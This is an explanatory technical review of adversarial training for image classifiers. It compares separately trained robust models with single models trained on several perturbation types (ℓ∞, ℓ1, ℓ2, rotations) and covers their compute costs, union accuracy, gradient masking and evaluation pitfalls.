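# Separate robust models for each attack type or one model trained on several: costs, and the baselines they set

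## Until 2018: adversarial training against one attack type, and what it costs

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that labels a picture, for example as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. The attacker usually computes the change using full access to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

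Of the many defences proposed against such attacks, adversarial training has held up best. The defender alters the training pictures the way an attacker would and trains the network on the altered versions. The defender has to choose the kinds of alteration beforehand, and a model trained against one kind usually stays weak against others. A defender who expects several kinds can train a separate model for each, or one model on all of them. Both options build on ordinary adversarial training against a single kind of attack.

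### What the attacker may change

An attack type is a family of allowed changes to an input. Most research defines the family with a norm, which measures the size of a change as a single number. For an image, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the pixel changes, ignoring their signs. The attacker may make any change whose norm is at most some radius ε, and the images this allows form a "ball" around the original.

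For example, a greyscale picture might have four pixels, with brightness 0.50, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The radii might be 0.10 for ℓ∞, 0.18 for ℓ2 and 0.30 for ℓ1.

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size | Which ball permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10, −0.10, +0.10, +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | ℓ∞ only |
| +0.12, +0.12, −0.04, +0.04 | 0.12 | 0.179 | 0.32 | ℓ2 only |
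| +0.30, 0, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | ℓ1 only |

So ℓ∞ permits a faint change everywhere at once, ℓ1 permits a large change in a few places, and ℓ2 falls somewhere between.

Four datasets recur in this research. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in a hundred classes. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

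On CIFAR-10 the usual radii are 8/255 for ℓ∞ (eight of the 255 brightness steps on a computer screen) and 0.5 for ℓ2. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses 12 for ℓ1. These numbers look so different because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a change of size 1.74 in ℓ2, more than three times the ℓ2 radius, and 96 in ℓ1, eight times the ℓ1 radius. An ℓ1 radius of 12 allows an attacker to change twelve colour values from 0 to 1, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. None of the three sets of allowed changes contains another, so a perfect defence against one would leave part of each of the others uncovered.

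Some attack types are not defined by norms on pixel values. The simplest are rotations and translations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that turning or shifting a picture slightly is enough to fool classifiers that were state of the art at the time. Shifting a picture by one pixel hardly alters it for a human viewer, yet it changes nearly every number in the file.

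StAdv, introduced by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, is a subtler, local version of the same idea. It gives each pixel its own small displacement, computes values between grid points by averaging the four nearest pixels, and adds a penalty when neighbouring pixels move in different directions, so the warp is smooth. The attack succeeded on about 99% of attempts against two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

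ReColor, from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), shifts colours instead. One function maps every colour to a new colour, so all pixels of the same red become the same slightly different red. The attack limits how far each colour can move, and a penalty pushes the function to move similar colours in similar ways. Because the shift is uniform, it can be fairly large before anyone notices. ReColor reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0%.

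For these two attack types, later experiments mostly take their settings from *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025), which uses a bound of 0.05 for StAdv and 0.06 for ReColor. Its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii are the same as above, except that ℓ2 rises to 1 on Imagenette. Dai and colleagues credit the StAdv bound to the original StAdv paper, but that paper uses 0.05 as the weight of the smoothness penalty and sets no hard limit on the warp, so the two versions of StAdv may not be equally strong.

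### Training on the worst case

The standard recipe comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

minimise over θ: the average over pictures x with labels y of [ the maximum over changes δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

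Here S is the set of allowed changes, such as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst allowed change for this picture and this network, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem. If the loss is small even at the inner maximum, no allowed change can fool the network on that picture, whatever method the attacker uses.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For the ℓ∞ ball it goes like this:

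1. Start from the picture plus a small random change inside the ball.
2. Run the picture forward through the network to get the loss, then run backward to get the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the ball, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
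5. Repeat from the second step until K steps are done.

For example, a pixel has an original value of 0.50, with a radius of 0.10 and a step size of 0.04. If the random start puts it at 0.47 and the gradient stays positive, it climbs to 0.51, 0.55 and 0.59. The next step would take it to 0.63, so the projection sets it back to 0.60. Other norms use different steps. An ℓ2 step is the gradient scaled to a fixed length, while the steepest ℓ1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient.

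The network then takes one ordinary training step on the attacked picture instead of the clean one. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the loss at the exact worst case is also the right gradient for the outer problem. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because PGD finds only an approximate worst case and the networks are not smooth. The main reason to trust the shortcut is that the adversarial loss does go down during training.

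For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8 (both out of 255). Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under 7-step PGD, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps, accuracy stayed above 89% against the strongest attacks they ran.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. PGD may miss a change to an input that would fool the model, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, and a better search can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD misses little. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist where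 no gradient-based method could find them.

### The price of one robust model

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch of pictures. Adversarial training with PGD needs a forward and a backward pass for each of the attack's K steps, plus one more of each for the weight update. A batch therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training, or 11 times for K = 10. Dai and colleagues train a single model for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) with a 10-step attack, which takes about as much computation as 1,100 ordinary epochs.

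Counting passes predicts that K-step adversarial training takes K + 1 times as long as ordinary training. This overstates measured times somewhat but gets the proportions about right. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and 7-step adversarial training took 5,418, a factor of 6.9 rather than the predicted 8. On CIFAR-100, the factors were 2.5 for two steps and 6.4 for seven, against predictions of 3 and 8.

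Counting passes is still better than counting hours, because hours depend heavily on other factors. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) lists 4,966 minutes for the original 7-step CIFAR-10 recipe and 69 minutes for its own 7-step run, which used a different network, a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic.

The obvious way to save computation is to reduce K. With K = 1, an epoch takes as much computation as two ordinary ones. Wong and colleagues showed that single-step training can work: starting from a random perturbation, it reached 46.06% accuracy against a strong PGD test after about 12 minutes of training. But the method is sensitive to step size. When they raised the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, the network scored 86.05% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. It had learned to withstand only the one-step attack it trained on, a failure they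 call catastrophic overfitting.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used classifies 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after ordinary training, and about eight points less after adversarial training. Network size also matters, since their smallest networks predicted the same class for every picture when trained against PGD.

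### Robust, average and union accuracy

A single robust accuracy is not enough to describe a model when there is more than one attack type. In this example, a classifier is tested on ten pictures against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv attacks in turn. A tick means that the classifier still labels the picture correctly.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
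| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| ℓ∞ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| ℓ2 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| StAdv | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Right under all three | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 20% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the three robust accuracies, here 60%. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every attack type, here 20%, because only pictures 8 and 9 meet that condition. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks mostly succeed on the same pictures, so adding the second lowers union accuracy only a little. StAdv succeeds on different pictures, which lowers it further. If all three attacks had succeeded on the same pictures, union accuracy would also have been 60%.

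Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define both measures as error rates. They prefer the union from a security standpoint because a real attacker will pick whichever attack works on a given picture. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. For example, a second classifier that fails on the same five pictures under every attack has 50% accuracy on both measures. Its average accuracy is worse than the 60% above, but its union accuracy is far better than the 20%.

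Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest robust accuracy against any single attack type, and it stays level or falls as attack types are added. A union accuracy over three attack types is therefore not comparable with one over four, even for the same model on the same test set.

### Models that only look robust

All of these accuracies are reliable only if the attack can find the input changes that fool the model. An attack that follows gradients is easy to disable without making the model any safer, because it fails whenever the gradients give it no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who searches differently will still find the harmful changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that year and found that seven relied on a form of masking.

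Masking can happen by accident. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand changes no decisions, but it moves the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to exactly zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the effect in one published CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under a gradient attack on the usual loss, and 40.22% under several different attacks together.

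AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can tune the test in a defence's favour, knowingly or not. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that stays the same when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping the ones that help. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

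Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scored 44.04%, not far below the original 45.8%. That small drop is evidence for the value of PGD training, though it also suggests that PGD is inadequate as the only test.

A careful evaluation needs both AutoAttack and union accuracy. AutoAttack takes the worst case over four ways of searching the same ball, while union accuracy takes it over different attack types. AutoAttack also works only with ℓp distances (such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), so it can't test claims of robustness to StAdv or ReColor. Spatial attacks may be harder to test anyway, because Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient methods do not reliably find the worst-case rotation or translation.

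Robustness to a single attack type has improved a good deal since these early results. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard that also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 now has 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. The 98 models in that category average 53.44% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

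## 2019: Tramèr and Boneh train one model on several attack types

Tramèr and Boneh tested on CIFAR-10 how well specialists, models adversarially trained against a single attack type, withstand other types. Their ℓ∞ specialist classified 71.0% of test pictures correctly under ℓ∞ attacks, but 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks and 8.9% when the attacker could rotate and shift the picture. Their rotation specialist scored 82.5% against rotations and shifts but 0.0% under ℓ∞ attacks. They then trained single models on several attack types at once and compared each one with a set of specialists, each facing only the attack type it was trained on.

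### MAX and AVG

Both of their training methods begin in the same way. For each training picture x with label y, the defender runs all n attacks separately and gets n altered versions, A₁(x) to Aₙ(x). The methods differ in how they use those versions:

MAX: minimise over θ the average over pictures of [ the largest of L(θ, A₁(x), y), …, L(θ, Aₙ(x), y) ]

AVG: minimise over θ the average over pictures of [ (1/n) · (L(θ, A₁(x), y) + … + L(θ, Aₙ(x), y)) ]

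MAX trains on the attacked version of each example that has the highest loss, and AVG trains on all the attacked versions. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The MAX loss on an example is then 1 if any attack succeeds, so MAX minimises the union error (100% minus union accuracy). The AVG loss is the share of attacks that succeed, so AVG minimises the average error. Real training needs a smooth loss, which only approximates these errors.

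MAX is also ordinary adversarial training with a larger set of allowed changes. The worst case over a union of sets is the worst of the individual sets' worst cases, so if every attack found its true maximum, MAX would exactly solve the single-attack problem with S equal to the union of all the sets.

For example, a training picture shows a truck, and the defender runs three attacks on it. The loss is the usual one, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to "truck".

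| Attack | Probability of "truck" | Loss | Weight in MAX | Weight in AVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 | 1/3 |
| ℓ1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rotation | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Loss that training reduces | | | 2.30 | 1.34 |

MAX discards the ℓ∞ and rotation versions and updates the network using only the ℓ1 version. If that brings the ℓ1 loss below 1.20, MAX uses the ℓ∞ version the next time the picture comes up. AVG trains on all three versions, including the rotated one, which the network already classifies fairly well.

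AVG and MAX can rank the same two networks differently. Suppose one set of weights gives losses of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.1 on this picture, and another gives 0.6 for each attack. The first set ranks higher under AVG because its mean loss is 0.57, but the second ranks higher under MAX because its largest loss is 0.6 rather than 1.5. A loss of 0.6 means the right label has a probability of 0.55, which is enough for a correct classification under every attack, while a loss of 1.5 means a probability of 0.22.

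### One model costs about as much to train as all the specialists

Training compute is counted in passes, as for a single model, and the weight update takes one pass for each version of a picture it uses. With n attacks of K steps each, AVG needs nK passes for the attacks and n for the update, or n(K + 1) in total, the same as n specialists together. MAX needs nK + 1 passes, plus n forward passes, which take little compute, to compare the final losses.

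On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained with 10 steps for ℓ∞ attacks and 20 for ℓ1. On MNIST, they used 40 steps for ℓ∞ and 100 each for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The table applies the count to these settings.

| Passes per training picture | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ specialist | 11 | 41 |
| ℓ1 specialist | 21 | 101 |
| ℓ2 specialist | – | 101 |
| All specialists together | 32 | 243 |
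| AVG | 32 | 243 |
| MAX (without the loss comparison) | 31 | 241 |

Training on n attacks therefore takes n times the computation of training on one only when all the attacks are equally long. On MNIST, training on all three norms takes six times the computation of training on ℓ∞ alone. Rotations and translations add less computation because the training attack tries ten random ones and keeps the worst, without computing gradients.

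AVG also needs more memory, because each update uses n versions of every picture in the batch. With the wide CIFAR-10 network, this overflowed the graphics card's memory, so Tramèr and Boneh had to halve the batch size and double the number of training steps.

A defender who trains one model on all the attack types therefore saves almost no training computation, but has only one model to store and run and doesn't have to guess which attack type was used on an incoming picture. Specialists depend on that guess, and Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two specialists may be robust to neither attack type. But when a new attack type appears, a defender with specialists only has to train one more, while a defender with a MAX or AVG model may have to retrain it on every type.

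Maini and colleagues state the same increase in computation, a factor equal to the number of attacks. Tramèr and Boneh left avoiding this increase as an open problem. It would require a fast way to search a union of perturbation sets directly, which they expected to be hard when the sets barely overlap, as with the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls. Shafahi and colleagues sped up training against one attack type by merging the attack's steps with the weight updates, but this method does not obviously extend to several types, particularly when some of the attacks do not use gradients.

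### A setting where no single model can match the specialists

A single model might fall short of the specialists merely because its training went badly. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some settings no model can match them at all. Their data model, which Tsipras and colleagues had introduced for another purpose, has two labels and d + 1 features:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
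- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₁ to x_d are independent normal draws with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

If d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η is 0.02. One weak feature alone barely helps predict the label, because its mean of 0.02 is tiny compared with its standard deviation of 1. But the sum of the weak features has a mean of +200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. If p₀ is 0.95, for example, the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time.

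The example has two attackers, an ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η = 0.04 and an ℓ1 attacker with radius 2. The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. For y = +1, this moves their means from 0.02 to −0.02, so the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite label. The same attacker can move the strong feature by only 0.04, which doesn't change its sign. The ℓ1 attacker uses its full radius on the strong feature and flips it from +1 to −1, or the reverse. Applying the same total change to the weak features would move their sum by only 2, compared with a typical size of 200.

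Each attack is easy to resist on its own. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, and one that adds up the weak features keeps 97.6% under the ℓ1 attack. But nobody can combine the two into a classifier that resists both attacks.

1. Start with an example labelled +1 and apply the ℓ∞ attack. The result has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
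2. Start with an example labelled −1 and apply the ℓ1 attack. The result again has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
3. These two kinds of input have the same distribution and opposite labels. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on them.
4. Swapping the labels in the first two steps gives the mirror case, a strong feature typical of −1 with weak features typical of +1. Let b be the probability of the answer +1 there.
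5. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack is then ½(a + 1 − b), and accuracy under the ℓ1 attack is ½(b + 1 − a). The two always add up to 1.

Average accuracy over the two attacks is therefore at most 50%, the same as always answering +1. The attacks in this argument make fixed changes that don't depend on the classifier, so an attacker who adapts to the classifier can only lower the figure. Union accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy, so the limit applies to it too.

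Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They define two attack types as mutually exclusive if every model has an average error of at least 1/C against them, where C is the number of classes. This threshold equals the error of a constant answer only when C is 2, as in all their theorems. With ten classes, the threshold would be 10%, while a constant answer would have an error of 90%.

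Demontis and colleagues had already shown the conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for linear classifiers in 2016, as a reviewer of Tramèr and Boneh's paper pointed out. Tramèr and Boneh's proof covers every classifier, but only on this one kind of data.

#### Rotations and translations

A similar result holds for ℓ∞ changes paired with rotations and translations. The features lie on a grid, and the strong feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. A small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to one of N positions. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49.

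The weak features all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing. The attacker gains only by swapping the strong feature with one of its neighbours. One of the 49 noisy values usually looks like the strong feature of the opposite label. The attacker puts that value in the strong feature's place and leaves the real one among the noise, where it barely stands out. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring those 49 positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but the ℓ∞ attack defeats that strategy.

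Any classifier's average error over the two attack types is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Tramèr and Boneh numerically estimated this lower bound at about 42.5% for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. In the same setting, separate classifiers can keep their error below 10% against each attack type.

#### How much of this applies to real images

The proof shows that a conflict is possible and gives a plausible reason, which is that resisting different attack types can require different features. Photographs may not behave this way, though, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and need not mean that adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice.

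There is also a more basic difference between the toy model and photographs. After the toy model's two attacks, nothing in the input separates one label from the other, whereas an adversarial change to a photograph, by definition, leaves the label visible to a person. People can recognize images despite both small ℓ∞ changes and small rotations, so some classifier can too, even if nobody knows how to train it.

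This reply is weaker on MNIST, where the usual radii are large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to turn 100 test digits into other digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. For 21 of them, more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label. A model that keeps the old label on those images counts as robust even though that label is now wrong.

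The conflict also depends on the radii. In the same toy model, with 10,000 weak features and p₀ raised to 0.977, a single classifier can resist both attacks most of the time if the ℓ∞ radius falls from 0.04 to 0.03, even if the ℓ1 radius rises from 2 to 3. The classifier adds two votes. The strong feature contributes either +3 or −3, and the weak features contribute their sum multiplied by 0.02, which averages 4 in favour of the right label with a standard deviation of 2. The ℓ∞ attack takes 6 off the weak vote, leaving 3 + 4 − 6 = 1 on average. The ℓ1 attack flips the strong vote, leaving −3 + 4 = 1 on average. Union accuracy is about 67%, compared with no more than 50% at the larger ℓ∞ radius. The theorem is therefore best read as a reason to measure the conflict on real images.

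### SLIDE, an ℓ1 attack fast enough for training

To train against ℓ1 changes, Tramèr and Boneh first needed an ℓ1 attack that was effective in few steps. The steepest ℓ1 step changes only one colour value, so a 20-step PGD attack could change at most 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker with unlimited time can run more steps, but adversarial training has to repeat the attack for every picture in every epoch, so the attack must be short. It must also be strong, because training on a weak attack gives no real robustness.

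Their replacement, the sparse ℓ1 descent attack (SLIDE), changes many values at each step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every colour value.
2. Keep only the values whose gradient is among the largest in size. At the 99th percentile, that is about 31 of the 3,072.
3. Leave out values that are already at 0 or 1 and would have to move further out.
4. Move the remaining values by equal amounts, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, with a fixed total ℓ1 length.
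5. Bring the total change back inside the ℓ1 ball and repeat.

SLIDE raised the loss far faster than plain ℓ1 PGD on undefended networks. SLIDE and EAD, a slower optimisation attack, each reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model trained only against ℓ1 attacks to 66.6%.

When Tramèr and Boneh trained with SLIDE at a fixed percentile, the network learned to resist only changes of that sparsity. They fixed this by drawing the percentile at random between 80 and 99.5 for each attack, so each step changes between about 15 and about 614 values. They also found ten steps too few and used 20, which is why the model trained only on ℓ1 attacks takes nearly twice as much compute to train as the one trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

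Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, later found a partial justification for SLIDE and a flaw in it. The justification comes from the limits on brightness. A value of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so an attacker with a large ℓ1 budget has to spread it over many values. For a random picture and a budget of ε, the steepest step within these limits changes more than 2ε values on average, or over 24 for a budget of 12. Changing many values at once, as SLIDE does, is therefore closer to the correct step than changing one.

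When SLIDE returns to the allowed set, it wastes budget because it first shrinks the change to fit the ℓ1 ball and only then cuts off whatever falls outside 0 to 1. For example, with a budget of 1, suppose a step proposes +1.0 for a value at 0.9 and +0.6 for a value at 0.2. Shrinking takes 0.3 off each, leaving +0.7 and +0.3. Cutting then reduces the +0.7 to +0.1, so the total change is 0.4. The exact projection applies both limits together, which reduces the first change to +0.1 and leaves the second at +0.6, for a total of 0.7.

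Croce and Hein built a stronger attack that uses the exact projection and adapts its sparsity as it runs. They tested it as part of an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models that other groups had trained on several norms. At radius 8, the combined attack lowered accuracy by 2 to 3.5 points more than SLIDE did. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 radius was 2000/255, or about 7.8, so their ℓ1 accuracies are probably a few points too high as well. They tested the specialists and the combined models with the same attacks, so the error in the gap between them should be smaller than the error in the accuracies.

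### How far one model falls short

Tramèr and Boneh used the accuracies of specialists, models each trained on one attack type, to estimate the best that a model trained on several types could do. If each specialist is the best possible model for its own attack type, a single model can at most match each specialist on that type. Its average accuracy then can't exceed the mean of the specialist accuracies, and its union accuracy can't exceed the lowest of them.

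This is an optimistic reference for union accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ specialist fails on 29.0% of pictures and the ℓ1 specialist on 33.8%. A single model with those two error rates would reach a union accuracy of 66.2% only if every picture it misclassified under the ℓ∞ attack were also misclassified under the ℓ1 attack. If the failures did not overlap at all, its union accuracy would be 37.2%.

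Tramèr and Boneh used a small convolutional network for MNIST and the same wide network as Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10. The MNIST radii were 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. The CIFAR-10 radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞, half the usual value, and about 7.8 for ℓ1, so the CIFAR-10 accuracies look high next to results at standard radii. Rotations went up to 30 degrees and shifts up to three pixels.

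Tramèr and Boneh tested each model on 1,000 pictures, using much stronger attacks than those used in training. The gradient attacks ran for 100 steps from 20 or 40 random starts, several other attacks used no gradients, and the spatial attack tried every small rotation and shift on a grid. In the table, every column after the second shows union accuracy in per cent, and the reference is the lowest specialist accuracy.

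| Dataset and attack types | Specialists, each on its own type | Reference | MAX | AVG | Best specialist under all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞, ℓ1 | 71.0, 66.2 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞, rotation-translation | 71.0, 82.5 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 8.7 |
| MNIST: ℓ∞, rotation-translation | 91.4, 94.6 | 91.4 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 0.2 |
| MNIST: ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 | 91.1, 78.5, 71.8 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 6.8 |

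Both methods of training on several attack types beat every specialist on union accuracy in all four settings, but the size of the gain varies a lot. Against ℓ∞ and rotations on CIFAR-10, no specialist reaches 10%, while the combined models reach 65%. The gain is smaller against ℓ∞ and ℓ1, where the ℓ1 specialist alone reaches 53.1% and MAX adds eight points for about one and a half times the computation.

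Both methods also fall short of the reference in every setting, by five to nine points in the first three and by 19 to 22 in the last. Part of the shortfall can come from the model being weaker than the specialist against a single attack type, and part from its failures on the different types not overlapping completely. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the MAX model scored 65.7% against ℓ∞ and 62.5% against ℓ1. Most of its 5.1-point shortfall comes from weaker ℓ1 robustness, and only 1.4 points come from incomplete overlap. With ℓ∞ and rotations, the model scored 69.6% against ℓ∞, close to the specialist's 71.0%, and most of the shortfall comes from images that only one of the two attacks can make it misclassify.

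The overlap is large overall, which Tramèr and Boneh take as a hint that some pictures are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

MAX has higher union accuracy than AVG in every row, as its objective would suggest, but by at most 2.5 points. With 1,000 test pictures, an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about three points, so these results do not establish that MAX is better. On clean pictures, neither method loses much more accuracy than the specialists do. When trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, MAX classified 91.2% of clean pictures correctly and AVG 91.1%, compared with 92.0% and 90.8% for the two specialists and 95.7% after ordinary training.

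Part of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 looks like a failure to generalise. Both combined models reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so the networks were large enough to fit all the attacked training images, and accuracy fell short only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they found no features that resist both attacks.

For rotations, there was evidently a better solution than the one adversarial training produced. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black corners, so a simple program could send pictures with black corners to the rotation specialist and the rest to the ℓ∞ specialist. This would reach the best possible average accuracy, about 76.8%, while AVG reached 73.0%.

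The reference is valid only if the specialists are as good as they can be. Maini and colleagues' ℓ1 specialist for CIFAR-10, trained at a radius of 12, had only 7.9% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. By the rule above, no single model could have a union accuracy over 7.9%, yet their AVG model reached 40.6% against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 together, and 54.0% against ℓ1 alone. It also beat the ℓ2 specialist on ℓ2 attacks, by 65.0% to 61.6%.

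The ℓ1 specialist had failed in training. Croce and Hein ran into the same problem and suspect that ordinary ℓ1 PGD always produces changes of about the same sparsity, so the network never trains on other sparsities. Tramèr and Boneh had seen a similar effect with a fixed percentile. With their adaptive attack, Croce and Hein trained an ℓ1 specialist that kept 60.3% accuracy at radius 12. The lowest specialist accuracy is therefore a useful baseline when the specialists are well trained, but it is not an upper limit for a model trained on several attack types.

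### Threshold filters on MNIST

Tramèr and Boneh got their worst result on MNIST, their simplest dataset. They had no trouble training a separate robust model for each of the three norms, but a single model trained on all three correctly classified only about half of the test digits under attack. They traced part of this drop to gradient masking and found its mechanism in the network's first layer.

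Almost every pixel of an MNIST digit is either 0 (background) or 1 (stroke). In the ℓ∞ specialist, most first-layer filters had very small weights, but three had a single large weight and acted as thresholds on individual pixels. Each computed either max(0, α(x − 0.3)) or max(0, α(x − 0.7)) for a pixel value x and a positive constant α. This thresholding is a real defence against ℓ∞ changes and takes very little computation. The 0.3 filter outputs zero until the pixel exceeds 0.3, and an ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.3 can raise a background pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filter removes the change.

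The threshold filter does not defend against attacks in the other norms. With an ℓ1 budget of 10, an attacker can turn ten background pixels fully white, which pushes them all past the threshold. But the filter's output is constant below the threshold, so its gradient at a background pixel is exactly zero. The loss is flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps, and an attacker who follows gradients cannot tell which ten pixels to choose.

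This difficulty does not affect attacks that ignore gradients. The Pointwise Attack, for example, starts from a heavily altered image that the network mislabels, then resets pixels one at a time to their original values as long as the label stays wrong. The model trained only on ℓ∞ attacks kept 66.9% accuracy under SLIDE and 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack. Against ℓ2 perturbations, it kept 78.1% under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the labels the network returns.

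The masking makes the ℓ∞ specialist harder to test, but it does more harm to a model trained on all three norms because it corrupts the training. Such a model learns the threshold filters to resist ℓ∞ changes. The filters then cause the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training to fail, so the training loss for those attacks falls without any real gain in robustness, leaving little to push the network towards real ℓ1 and ℓ2 robustness. The MAX model scored 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD, 59.7% under the Boundary Attack, and 56.0% against all the ℓ2 attacks combined.

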